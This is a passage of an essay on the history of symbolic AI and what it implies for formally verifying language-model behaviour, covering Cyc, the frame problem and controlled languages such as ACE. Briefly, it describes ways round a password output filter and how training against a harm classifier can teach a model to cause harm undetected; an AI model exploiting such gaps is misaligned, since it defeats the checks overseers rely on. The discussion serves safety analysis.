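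$$\forall x\, (\mathrm{Swede}(x) \Rightarrow \mathrm{sleeps}(x))$$

The method also predicts when a sentence is ambiguous. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". A grammar like Montague's can build the first sentence in two ways. It can form "has a king" and then add "every Swede", or it can form "every Swede has him" and then put "a king" in place of "him". The results are different formulas:

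$$\forall x\, (\mathrm{Swede}(x) \Rightarrow \exists y\, (\mathrm{king}(y) \wedge \mathrm{has}(x, y)))$$

$$\exists y\, (\mathrm{king}(y) \wedge \forall x\, (\mathrm{Swede}(x) \Rightarrow \mathrm{has}(x, y)))$$

The sentence "Every Swede has a king" has two readings. The first allows each Swede to have a different king, while the second requires them all to share one. One can prove that the second implies the first and that the first does not imply the second. But the grammar gives "Every Swede has a mother" the same two readings, and nothing in it indicates that Swedes share a king but have different mothers.

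Montague's full logic handled harder cases. "John finds a unicorn" implies that a unicorn exists, whereas "John seeks a unicorn" has a reading that doesn't, and his system derives both results. No earlier account of English had been this precise, and linguists still build on his system.

The theory leaves most word meanings unspecified. It translates "king" as a symbol for some set of individuals in each possible situation, without determining which individuals. Montague added explicit conditions for a few words, such as the condition that someone can find a unicorn only if one exists. His best-known fragment has just eight common nouns, including "pen". To represent Bar-Hillel's two senses, a linguist could give the word two symbols, pen₁ and pen₂. The grammar would then derive two exact formulas for "The box was in the pen", without any basis for choosing between them. The theory also leaves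 context unresolved. It translates a pronoun such as "he" as a variable, and somebody outside the theory has to decide whom it refers to.

### Cyc

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began to write the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed. His project, Cyc, aimed to encode in logic, by hand, the common sense that ordinary encyclopedias leave out because every reader already knows it. Lenat (1995) gives examples: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

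Cyc's staff found such facts by reading random pieces of text and asking what facts the writer had relied on. One example was "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Here "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" is replaced with "roof", it refers to the barn. Readers can tell because they know that horses have heads and barns have roofs. Staff then generalised the fact as far as possible, to "animals have heads", and added related facts, such as that a horse keeps the same head all its life and that the head is about a tenth the size of the body.

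Cyc's staff dealt with the problem of infinitely many facts by generalising. They would have needed on the order of 100 million rules to state separately that no moose is a mouse, and so on for each pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Instead, they loaded the biological classification of species and wrote one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one belongs to the other.

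Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc infers that a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc has rules that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that an accomplishment by someone you love makes you happy, and that happy people smile. It assumes that the person is not smiling, combines this with the rules and reaches a contradiction.

Each step in Cyc's reasoning is logically valid, but the conclusion is only very likely, because nearly every rule in Cyc is true only by default. For example, teachers usually work sitting down, but gym teachers usually don't, unless they are recovering from an injury. Cyc therefore collects arguments for and against an answer and generally prefers the more specific ones. Lenat and Marcus put "theorem proving" in quotation marks when describing this process because it produces a strong argument rather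 than a guaranteed theorem.

Rules can also conflict because they belong to different settings. Cyc divides its knowledge into contexts called microtheories, about 10,000 of which had names by 2023. It can therefore hold, without contradiction, that there are several Jedi in its Star Wars context and none in its real-world context. When a new rule contradicted an old one, a software tool alerted the staff, who could assign the two to separate contexts. Contexts also reduce repetition, since statements in the context for 2023 needn't each mention the year.

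Lenat wanted a logic that could represent anything people say, including beliefs about other people's beliefs, but reasoning in such a logic is slow. By 2023 Cyc had more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs, each fast at one kind of problem, such as following chains of location or balancing chemical equations. It also had a general theorem prover as a last resort, but Lenat writes in a footnote that his team had switched it off about ten years earlier because it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row.

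Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc contained tens of millions of hand-written assertions and had taken 2,000 person-years. In *Cyc*, a critical history of the project, Liu gives totals of 30 million rules and $200 million, or about $7 a rule.

Cyc had paying customers. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, it looked for chains of cause and effect that might explain a statistical link between a mutation and a disease. Researchers could then check the chains' further predictions against patient records. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit together know each other.

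Opinions of Cyc differ. Marcus writes in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* that Lenat was the first person to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) is sympathetic to Cyc's aims but describes outsiders' reception of it as lukewarm, possibly because the system was closed.

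Liu is the harshest and considers Cyc a failure. Lenat, its founder, repeatedly predicted that Cyc would reach a point where it could learn mostly by reading, but Liu finds no evidence that this ever happened. Secrecy makes the stronger claims for Cyc difficult to assess, but Lenat and Marcus concede that its understanding of English was often not good enough and was certainly worse than ChatGPT's in 2023. Cyc could use templates to turn its logic into stilted English, but translating open-ended English into logic still needed people after nearly forty years.

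### Learning translation from examples

A statistical approach had been available from the beginning. In 1949 Warren Weaver, whose memorandum helped start research on machine translation, suggested that a program could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel thought this worked only for intelligent readers, and his full survey of the field, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), has a section on the "overestimation of statistics".

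Around 1990 a group at IBM, led by Frederick Jelinek and including Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, built a French-to-English system with almost no hand-written linguistic rules. They used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. Given a French sentence f, the system looks for the English sentence e that maximises

$$P(e) \times P(f \mid e)$$

The first factor is the probability of the English sentence e, estimated from how often its words follow one another in English text. This probability is higher for fluent English. The second factor is the probability that e would be translated into French as f, estimated from the paired sentences, and it is higher when e has the right content.

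In an early test on 73 short sentences, 48% of the translations were acceptable. The group then added a way to choose between senses. For the French verb "prendre", which can mean "take" or "make", the program used the noun that followed, since "prendre une décision" is "make a decision". The program found such clues automatically by measuring which ones best predicted the translation, and using them reduced the system's errors by 13%.

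Such a system could translate "The box was in the pen" correctly only by luck. Suppose it translates from English into French and scores the fluency of each word using the two words before it. It chooses between "stylo" (a writing pen) and "parc" (a playpen) based only on "dans le" ("in the"), so it will pick the same noun for a box in a pen as for ink in a pen.

Statistical systems nevertheless replaced rule-based ones in most research, because they improved with more data and nobody had to write the rules. Neural networks overtook them during the 2010s. These networks can take in a whole passage at once, and current language models translate Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly, so his claim that no "imaginable" program could do so was wrong. Weaver's idea was closer to the truth, although he didn't foresee that the program would first have to train on an enormous amount of other text.

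### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test meant to require common sense. He named it after Winograd, whose 1972 book contains a sentence of the kind the test uses. Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern developed the idea in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). In the best-known example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", the task is to say what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", the answer is the suitcase.

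The two versions differ by only one word, so grammar doesn't help. The designers also tried to exclude questions that a program could answer just by knowing which words tend to occur together. A program that guesses gets half of the test questions right, and people get more than 90% right. The trophy sentence depends on the same kind of fact as Bar-Hillel's, that a thing has to be smaller than its container.

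At a competition in 2016, the best program scored 58%. Language models then made quick progress after training on large amounts of text, without being given a list of facts about trophies and suitcases. GPT-2 reached about 71% in 2019. Later that year, a model called RoBERTa reached 90% on the standard set of 273 questions, after extra training on thousands of similar ones.

Part of this success came from flaws in the questions. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", a program can pick the lions just because "lion" and "predator" often occur together. The researchers who trained RoBERTa therefore built a larger test, WinoGrande, and filtered out questions with such clues. RoBERTa scored 79% on it, while people scored 94%, and later models have closed most of that gap. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), which Davis and Morgenstern co-wrote, accepts that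 programs have beaten the original test but cautions against treating a high score as proof of common sense.

A score also doesn't show how a model reached its answers. When Cyc answers a question, it can list every rule it used, and a person can check each one. A language model's knowledge that a trophy has to be smaller than the suitcase it's packed in is spread across the model's weights, so nobody can look it up as a written rule.

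## Why symbolic AI failed at language, and whether the reasons apply to verification

Most people agree that hand-written rules never worked for open-ended language, but they disagree about why, and the explanations have different consequences for verification. If the rules took too much work to write, machines that produce formal text with little human effort could now complete them. If people know some things that nobody can write down, automating the writing won't help, and a formal specification of harmless speech may be impossible.

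### A background that nobody can list

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that understanding rests on a background of skills, habits and shared concerns rather than a collection of facts. *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) considers a bet on a horse race. A program could weigh each horse's age, past results, jockey and competition. But a horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or its jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner. Nobody would list such facts in advance, yet a person who heard them would see that they matter. Rules for deciding what matters don't solve the problem, because the program would need further rules to decide when to apply those, and so on without end.

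Terry Winograd, who had built SHRDLU, came to a similar view. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores imagine someone who asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the eggplant. This is true by a chemist's definition of water but no use to a thirsty person. Defining water as something drinkable would fix this case but fail for someone who wants to keep the refrigerator dry. The right definition depends on why the person is asking.

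John McCarthy, who had proposed in the 1950s that programs should reason in logic, accepted part of this description. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), he grants that common sense has to work without a clear boundary between what it is reasoning about and the rest of the world. His answer was non-monotonic logic, which lets a program draw a conclusion by default and withdraw it when it learns something new. Such a program could assume that a horse is healthy until someone mentions goldenrod, but it would still have to know that goldenrod matters.

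Language models provide a stronger reply, because they show that a machine can learn much of this background from text. A current model has no trouble with the eggplant example. But language models don't refute Dreyfus's narrower claim that nobody can write the background out as facts and rules, and a specification has to be written out. If he was right, a formal definition of "harm" will always have cases that its authors didn't foresee, however many exceptions they add.

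### What an action leaves unchanged

Logicians ran into a more technical difficulty, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) illustrates it with a man called John, who wakes up and then eats breakfast. An axiom that waking up makes a person awake isn't enough to infer that John is still awake after breakfast. Someone has to add an axiom that eating breakfast leaves people awake, another that it leaves a loaded gun loaded, and so on. With 1,000 facts and 100 kinds of event, there could be up to 100,000 such axioms, nearly all stating that an event leaves a fact unchanged.

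McCarthy's proposal was to assume by default that facts persist. Let T(f, s) mean that fact f is true in situation s, and let AB(f, e, s) mean that f is "abnormal", so that event e may put an end to it. One axiom then replaces the whole list:

$$T(f, s) \wedge \neg AB(f, e, s) \;\Rightarrow\; T(f, \mathrm{result}(e, s))$$

The logic also needs the assumption that there are as few abnormalities as possible. McCarthy's method for this, circumscription, considers only minimal models of the axioms. A model here is a complete account that fits the axioms, and it is minimal if no other model's abnormalities are a proper subset of its own. A conclusion follows if it is true in every minimal model.

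Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, both at Yale, tried this on a very short story, now called the Yale shooting problem. A man is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots him. Besides the persistence rule, there are three axioms:

1. The man is alive at the start.
2. After loading, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, shooting makes the man dead, and this is an abnormality with respect to his being alive.

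No axiom makes anything abnormal about waiting, so the gun should stay loaded and the man should die. But there are two minimal models:

| Model | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | Only abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded | Dead | Shooting ends "alive" |
| Unintended | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded | Alive | Waiting ends "loaded" |

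In the unintended model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait without any cause. This is an abnormality, but it avoids a later one because firing the unloaded gun doesn't kill the man. Each model has only one abnormality, and the two are different, so both models are minimal. We can therefore conclude only that the man is either alive or dead at the end. Hanks and McDermott got the same result in two other non-monotonic logics.

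Solutions appeared quickly. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which rules out the model with the unloaded gun. McCarthy reported that his group had taken a few months to produce two new formalisms that solved the problem. Hanks and McDermott objected that the preference for late abnormalities was now producing the conclusion, and that researchers had chosen it because they already knew the answer they wanted.

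In *Rigor mortis*, Birnbaum (1991) shows how easily such a preference goes wrong. If we add to the story that the man survives, the logic infers that the gun became unloaded in the split second before the shot, since that is as late as possible. A person who had left the room for twenty minutes would think it far more likely that the gun became unloaded during that time. Birnbaum's explanation is that people prefer stories in which events have known causes, and that their confidence depends on how many of the causes they think they know.

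In 1991 Raymond Reiter published a solution that makes this dependence explicit. For each fact, it lists everything that can change it:

- The gun is loaded after an event if and only if the event was loading, or the gun was loaded before.
- The man is alive after an event if and only if he was alive before and the event was not a shot from a loaded gun.

Ordinary deduction now gives the right answer. The gun is loaded, stays loaded during the wait, and kills the man. The proof depends on the assumption, expressed by "if and only if", that the lists of causes are complete. If an accomplice removed the bullets, the conclusion would be false.

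The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs to succeed in the real world. A car starts when the driver turns the key, unless the battery is flat, the tank is empty, there is a potato in the exhaust pipe, or something else has gone wrong. In *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, Baker and Ginsberg use their solution to the Yale shooting problem to reason about a world of blocks where actions can fail in this way. In *Perceptual Reasoning*, John Pollock proposes solutions to both problems, which he implemented in a program called OSCAR. Default reasoning lets a program act sensibly by assuming that nothing is wrong unless it has a reason to think otherwise. It can't guarantee its conclusions, because a new fact can overturn them.

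Program verifiers handle the frame problem much as Reiter did. In Dafny, a method declares which objects it may modify, and the verifier proves that it changes nothing else. This works because the verifier has the whole program and can check every instruction that writes to memory. Nobody has an equivalent list of everything a piece of advice might change once someone reads it. The frame and qualification problems are therefore likely to cause trouble for specifications about a reply's consequences, but not for specifications about its text.

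### Names that mean something only to the reader

A decade before the shooting problem, McDermott attacked his colleagues' habit of giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces the passage, in which he complains that a researcher who does this is "merely begging the question". He recommends calling the main loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believes it understands anything.

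His test works on specifications too. Compare these two:

$$\forall r\,(\mathrm{Output}(r) \Rightarrow \neg\,\mathrm{Harmful}(r)) \qquad\qquad \forall r\,(\mathrm{Output}(r) \Rightarrow \neg\,\mathrm{G0034}(r))$$

A verifier treats two specifications identically if they differ only in the name of a predicate, and renaming the predicate turns a proof of one into a proof of the other. A specification that uses the name "harmful" sounds more reassuring only because a human reader knows what the word means. What the proof shows depends on how the predicate is defined. McCarthy accepted ordinary words as reminders, provided that nobody "tries to sneak the extra connotations back in" without changing the axioms to match.

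Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how symbols could mean anything to a machine. He imagines learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains unfamiliar characters with more unfamiliar characters, so the learner never reaches a meaning. Harnad argues that a purely symbolic program is in the same position because it manipulates symbols by their shape alone. If he is right, adding more rules like Cyc's "horses have heads" would link more symbols to each other without giving them meaning.

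Defenders of symbolic AI usually replied that symbols get their meaning from being connected to the world in the right way, for instance through a camera. Harnad thought this underestimated the hardest part, which is picking out horses from everything else. He proposed a hybrid in which learned detectors, possibly neural networks, find the features that distinguish a horse from a mule or a donkey. The names of these categories then serve as basic symbols that can be combined to define others, so that "zebra" can be defined as a horse with stripes.

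A verifier doesn't need to understand its symbols, so Harnad's argument doesn't undermine its proofs. But the argument does show that the difficulty lies in connecting the word "harmful" to actual replies, which the oracle does in the work on language models. If the oracle is a trained classifier, the system is much like Harnad's hybrid, and the proof is about whatever the classifier has learned to detect.

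### The cost of writing everything down

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, offered a more hopeful explanation. They argued that programs were brittle because they lacked the general knowledge people fall back on when they meet something unexpected. Their remedy was to enter a huge amount of this knowledge by hand, until the program had enough to learn the rest by reading. On this view, logic can express common sense, and the obstacle is the labour. Cyc tested this approach, and it still needed people to translate open-ended English into logic. That result fits Dreyfus's view as well as it fits the view that the job was too big.

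*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that building human knowledge into AI systems was a mistake even where it was feasible. Doing so helps in the short run but then holds progress back, while general methods that use more computation, namely search and learning, eventually work better. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that people should stop looking for simple ways to describe them.

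Sutton's argument is about how to make a system capable, so it is not an argument against specifications, which state what counts as success. His chess example depends on a specification, because somebody had to write down how the pieces move and what checkmate is, which takes about a page, before a computer could search millions of positions for a way to win. Formal verification also works best when the specification is short and the search is hard. "Be helpful and do no harm" has no comparable rulebook, and where the rule concerns what a user will believe or want, writing one would require describing the contents of minds.

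These explanations differ most in their predictions about what will happen now that AI systems can write large amounts of formal text. If Lenat and Feigenbaum were right, such systems could supply the missing axioms, and good specifications of everyday concepts should follow. If Dreyfus was right, the systems will produce longer definitions with more exceptions, and those definitions will still fail on unusual cases.

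### McDermott gives up on logic

In *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987), McDermott gave up a view he had once held, that before writing a program, researchers should write down in logic the knowledge it needs. Reichgelt (1987) counts him among the "logicists" who held this view, alongside McCarthy and Hayes. McDermott's earlier paper, *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans* (1982), had offered a logic for proving things about facts, events and plans, with an analysis of the frame problem.

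He argued that the plan made sense only if much of human reasoning were deduction, because a researcher could then check a set of axioms by working out what follows from them. But most reasoning is not deductive. Someone who sees an empty soda cup and works out how it got there is guessing at a cause, and the guess does not follow logically from what they see. To find out whether the axioms capture what people know, the researcher therefore has to go back to programming and write a program that uses them in some way other than deduction.

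McCarthy replied that deduction is still an essential part of such reasoning. In planning, for instance, a person builds a model of the situation and does "something very like proving a plan will work" within it. Deciding whether the model fits the world takes other kinds of reasoning as well. He promised that the logicists would continue their work, and bet that anyone who devised a rival formalism would reintroduce most of logic.

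Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, agreed with McDermott that reasoning is mostly not deduction, because logic alone can't tell a reasoner which of the endless valid conclusions are worth drawing. But he wanted to keep specifying systems before building them, which he called the "enduring attraction" of the logicist method. He thought the specification should cover a system's preferences and plans as well as its beliefs, and admitted that most of the formal vocabulary for this did not yet exist.

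Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that writing the knowledge down first is like programming in a style where "one must first get the specifications right", which, in their experience with expert systems, nobody can do. Much of what experts know is in no textbook, and they don't think to mention it until they watch a program do something stupid and explain what it should have done. On this view, the only way forward is to write something, run it and correct it repeatedly.

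Only part of McDermott's critique applies to verification. His claim that most thinking is not deductive is no objection to a verifier, whose whole job is deduction. But he also argues that nobody can tell whether axioms are right by inspecting them, which is a serious problem for verification because a specification is a set of axioms too. In the Yale shooting problem, for example, two experts wrote a handful of axioms about a story they understood perfectly, and the axioms did not imply the conclusion they intended.

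### The argument by analogy

Birnbaum, who shared McDermott's doubts about logicism, connected them to program verification. Some logicists defended their methods by saying that they let researchers prove things about programs. Birnbaum questioned whether the things they could prove were interesting, and cited a 1979 paper by Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They had argued that mathematicians trust a proof because other mathematicians read, discuss and use it, and that nobody will do this for a long, tedious proof about software. They also argued that the step from what people want to a formal specification has to be informal. Birnbaum doubted that AI systems would "prove more tractable".

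Software can now check proofs, which answers the complaint that nobody will read them. In comments on *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*, Steve Omohundro, who advocates provably safe AI, blames the 1979 paper for setting computer science back by decades. But a proof checker can't help with the informal step, where the history of symbolic AI seems most relevant. The argument from that history given below is a reconstruction, since Birnbaum, Doyle, and Bobrow and Stefik each supply only a piece of it, and none of them was writing about language models.

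1. To verify how a system behaves in language, somebody has to state formally what its utterances mean or what counts as harm.
2. Symbolic AI tried to state such things and failed.
3. The causes of that failure still hold.

If all three are true, the verification of behaviour in language should fail too. Each of them is partly false.

### Two rules: a password and a misleading answer

Whether a checker has to deal with meaning depends on the rule. For example, the rule "never output the password tulip-4471" can be specified as "no output contains the string tulip-4471". A short program can search every reply before the user sees it and substitute a refusal if it finds the string. Proving this program correct is no harder than proving that a function returns the larger of two numbers, and the proof holds whatever the language model does. The frame problem doesn't arise, because the rule is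 only about the text. Grounding isn't a problem either, because the rule concerns the shape of the symbols, which is all that a computer can use in Harnad's account.

This rule is weaker than its author probably wanted. The model could still spell the password backwards, translate "tulip" into Dutch, or split the password across two replies. The filter itself can also reveal the password. If a user asks the model to repeat one guess after another, the guess that triggers a refusal is the right one. Finding a four-digit code this way would take at most 10,000 tries.

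Surprisingly, the stronger rule "never reveal the password" also has a formal definition that doesn't mention meaning. Changing the password must make no difference to what the user sees:

$$P(r \mid \text{prompt}, k_1) = P(r \mid \text{prompt}, k_2)$$

for every reply r, every prompt and every pair of passwords k₁ and k₂. Computer scientists call a condition of this kind noninterference, a term that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. It covers Dutch, spelling backwards and codes that nobody has thought of. Proving it about a model that has the password in its instructions looks hopeless, and it is probably false. But a developer can make it true by never giving the model the password and leaving logins to a separate program.

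Now take "never mislead the user". The answer about the eggplant is true and misleading, so checking for truth is not enough. A first attempt at a definition might be that reply r misleads user u if it causes u to believe something false:

$$\exists p\,\big(\neg p \;\wedge\; \neg \mathrm{Believes}_{\text{before}}(u, p) \;\wedge\; \mathrm{Believes}_{\text{after}}(u, p)\big)$$

This misses replies that strengthen a false belief the user already had. To apply it, a checker would need knowledge of the world to determine which of the user's possible beliefs are false, and a theory of the user's mind to predict which of them the reply will produce. Until someone supplies that theory, the name "Believes" has no more meaning in the specification than McDermott's arbitrary label "G0034".

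But a checker doesn't have to be exact, as long as its mistakes are on the safe side. Nora Ammann makes this point in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*, which defends proposals to check an AI system's outputs against a formal model of the world. She calls a model that errs this way a sound overapproximation. For example, the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be reliable even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. The password rule can be overapproximated too. A filter that blocked every reply containing a digit would enforce it, but would also block many harmless replies.

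The drawback is far greater for "never mislead". "The bank closes at five" will mislead a user who has a different branch in mind or doesn't realise that tomorrow is a holiday. A checker that had to rule out every such misunderstanding would block almost everything. Withholding an answer could also mislead, because someone who asks whether a mushroom is poisonous and gets no warning may conclude that it is safe. One commenter on Ammann's post asks how anybody could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI system won't exploit it.

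Developers can replace the rule with one that is easier to check, such as requiring every figure in a reply to match a database. That would catch an invented number, but it would pass a reply that said a fund gained 9% last year and left out that it had lost 40% the year before.

Some researchers hope that the most important rules will turn out to be like the password. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which explains a proposal by David Dalrymple, calls one version of this hope the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that people can find an adequate formal model of coarse preferences, such as avoiding catastrophes, without formalising everything they value. This seems plausible for a catastrophe with a physical definition, such as a reactor exceeding a certain temperature, but less plausible for one brought about by persuading people.

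### Where hand-written rules worked

Symbolic AI succeeded in some areas. Bobrow and Stefik pointed to expert systems that solved problems "widely recognized as being difficult", and they credited the knowledge in these systems rather than clever search methods. One of the best known, XCON, worked out which parts belonged in each order for the Digital Equipment Corporation's computers, and by 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders. SHRDLU could process English sentences about its blocks. In each case, somebody could list the kinds of object involved and what could happen to them.

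Such programs could not detect when a question fell outside their field. Lenat often pointed out that a medical program, given the details of a rusty car, might diagnose measles. A proof that assumes a restricted setting has the same weakness, because it remains logically valid even when the system leaves that setting and the proof no longer applies. Somebody also has to check whether the system is still in that setting. For a self-driving car, that might mean detecting snow. For conversation, it means detecting that a user has changed the subject or started using the same words differently, which is itself a problem of understanding language.

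Omohundro argues that engineers needn't verify arbitrary systems, because they can design theirs to be verifiable. He is replying to Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, which doubts that anyone can write complete symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology. A sceptic who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the guaranteed safe AI framework sees a bait and switch in arguments like Omohundro's. In the comments on Ammann's post, the sceptic complains that advocates have in mind well-understood closed domains, which exclude natural language, when they discuss feasibility, but current and near-future AI in general when they discuss importance. The success of expert systems supports Omohundro on feasibility, but it doesn't answer the sceptic, because the most widely used AI systems will talk about anything.

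The record of machine translation is also less discouraging for a checker than it looks, because a translator has to produce something for every sentence and pick the right reading, while a checker may refuse a sentence. Bar-Hillel's example of a program that reduced a sentence to 81 possible renderings was no use as a translator, but a checker could examine all 81 and pass the sentence only if every one obeyed the rule, without determining which one the speaker meant. This works only if the list of readings is complete and the rule has a formal definition for each reading. Both conditions are realistic for a rule about which files a command may delete. The rule "never mislead" has no such definition, and the eggplant example shows that even a sentence with a single literal reading can mislead.

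### Background knowledge inside a network

Symbolic AI failed partly because it needed so much human labour, and this is the cause that has changed the most. Machines now write formal statements and proofs that would once have taken people years, and language models have the common sense that Cyc's staff were trying to enter by hand. A developer who wants a test for harmful replies can now collect examples, train a classifier and use it as the oracle, instead of writing a definition of harm themselves. The classifier's weights and cut-off score give a precise mathematical definition that a verifier can use.

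But nobody can read that definition the way they could read one of Cyc's rules, so the developer can only go back to testing the classifier on more examples. Better understanding is unlikely to arrive by itself. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues from the bitter lesson that the fastest route to more powerful systems will probably continue to shed little light on how they work.

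The classifier's mistakes also matter more once a system has to satisfy it. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to one request in 1,000 and the classifier misses one harmful reply in 100. If the two are unrelated, a filter based on the classifier lets through about one harmful reply per 100,000 requests. Now suppose the developer trains the model until a verifier can prove that the classifier would never flag its output. The classifier then misses every harmful reply the model can still give. The training may have removed most of the harm, or it may have taught the model to cause harm in ways the classifier doesn't detect, and the proof is the same in both cases.

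Bobrow and Stefik would advise the developer to treat the specification as a draft and correct it whenever it lets something bad through. Engineers already do this, and it works for rules whose violations are noticed. If a filter fails to catch the password written in reverse, somebody may notice the break-in, and the next version can cover that case. The method works less well for a rule against misleading users, because a user who has been misled usually doesn't know it and can't report it.

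## Controlled natural languages

Bar-Hillel's imaginary program had to translate "The box was in the pen" as it stood, but an engineer writing a safety rule for a computer can avoid words with two senses and sentences with two structures. A controlled natural language restricts writers in this way. Kuhn's *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (2014) defines one as a constructed language that is based on a single natural language, has a narrower vocabulary, grammar or range of meanings, and keeps most of that language's natural properties. English speakers should therefore be able to understand most of a controlled English without training. The definition excludes Esperanto, which has no single base language, and the notation of logic.

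The wish for an unambiguous language is much older than controlled languages. In 1668 the English clergyman John Wilkins published a language in which a word's spelling gives its place in a classification of everything. "De" means element, "deb" means fire and "deba" means flame. Gottfried Leibniz hoped to turn reasoning into arithmetic. In a sketch from 1679, he gave "animal" the number 2 and "rational" the number 3, so that "man", a rational animal, became 6. Anyone could then confirm that every man is an animal by checking that 6 is divisible by 2. Both schemes depended on a complete analysis of human concepts, which nobody has produced. Controlled languages are less ambitious because they keep ordinary words and mostly leave their meanings to the reader.

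### Languages for people and languages for machines

Kuhn found 100 controlled languages based on English, the oldest from 1930. Of these, 45 aim to make text easier for people to understand and 54 aim to represent it formally, but only three aim to do both.

Simplified Technical English, which the aerospace industry uses for its manuals, is a controlled language meant for human readers. It has about 60 rules and a dictionary of approved words. Writers may use a word only in its approved meaning and part of speech, and may not string more than three nouns together. These restrictions make manuals clearer for mechanics whose first language isn't English, but a computer still can't reliably work out what the sentences mean.

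Such rules are also hard to enforce. Caterpillar, the maker of construction machinery, introduced a controlled English in 1971 so that it would not have to translate its service manuals. The language had 800 to 1,000 words, each with one meaning, so "right" meant only the opposite of "left". But its grammar consisted of advice such as "Avoid long and complicated sentences", and the company dropped it in 1982, partly because it could not enforce the guidelines.

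A controlled language meant for formal representation has a grammar that a program can apply. The program translates sentences that fit the grammar into logic and rejects all others.

### One sentence in Attempto Controlled English

Attempto Controlled English (ACE) is one of the best-known controlled natural languages. Researchers at the University of Zurich presented it in 1996 as a language for software specifications. An example of a sentence in ACE is "Every customer inserts a card with a code."

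In ordinary English, "with a code" can describe the card, which has a code on it, or the inserting, which the customer does by means of a code. The customers may also have different cards or all share one, like the Swedes and their king. This gives at least four readings, and ACE has a different wording for each:

| What the code belongs to | Cards | Wording in ACE |
|---|---|---|
| The inserting | May differ | Every customer inserts a card with a code. |
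| The card | May differ | Every customer inserts a card that has a code. |
| The inserting | One for all | There is a card that every customer inserts with a code. |
| The card | One for all | There is a card that has a code and that every customer inserts. |

Two rules from Attempto's *ACE 6.7 Interpretation Rules* determine the reading of the original sentence. A phrase such as "with a code" always modifies the verb, never the noun. And words like "every" and "a" take effect in the order in which they appear, so "a card" may pick out a different card for each customer. In simplified form, the result is

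$$\forall x\,\big(\mathrm{customer}(x) \Rightarrow \exists y\,\exists z\,\exists e\,(\mathrm{card}(y) \wedge \mathrm{code}(z) \wedge \mathrm{insert}(e, x, y) \wedge \mathrm{with}(e, z))\big)$$

Here e is the act of inserting, and with(e, z) connects the code to that act. For "a card that has a code", the last term becomes has(y, z), which connects the code to the card.

To produce this formula, the parser first builds a structure that records each thing the text has introduced, so that "the card" in a later sentence can refer to a card introduced earlier. *Logical Background* (Fuchs and Kaljurand, 2006) shows how this structure becomes a formula of first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". Montague's grammar also gave English sentences exact formulas, but it gave an ambiguous sentence several formulas, whereas ACE allows only one.

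Attempto Controlled English (ACE) interprets a sentence by its structure alone, without considering which meaning is likely. Fuchs, Kaljurand and Kuhn (2008), in *Attempto Controlled English for Knowledge Representation*, give the example "A man sees a girl with a green dress". ACE attaches "with a green dress" to the verb, as if the man used the dress to see her. In ACE, "A cat is an animal" means only that at least one cat is an animal. A parser with common sense would guess the intended meaning more often, but its users could not predict when it would guess wrong. Because ACE's rules are fixed, users can learn which sentences it reads differently from ordinary English.

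The parser also has no information about what nouns, verbs and adjectives mean. It treats "unacceptable" as unrelated to "acceptable" until a user adds the sentence "Everything that is not acceptable is unacceptable." Replacing "customer" with McDermott's "G0034" throughout a text would not invalidate any proof.

### What a program can check

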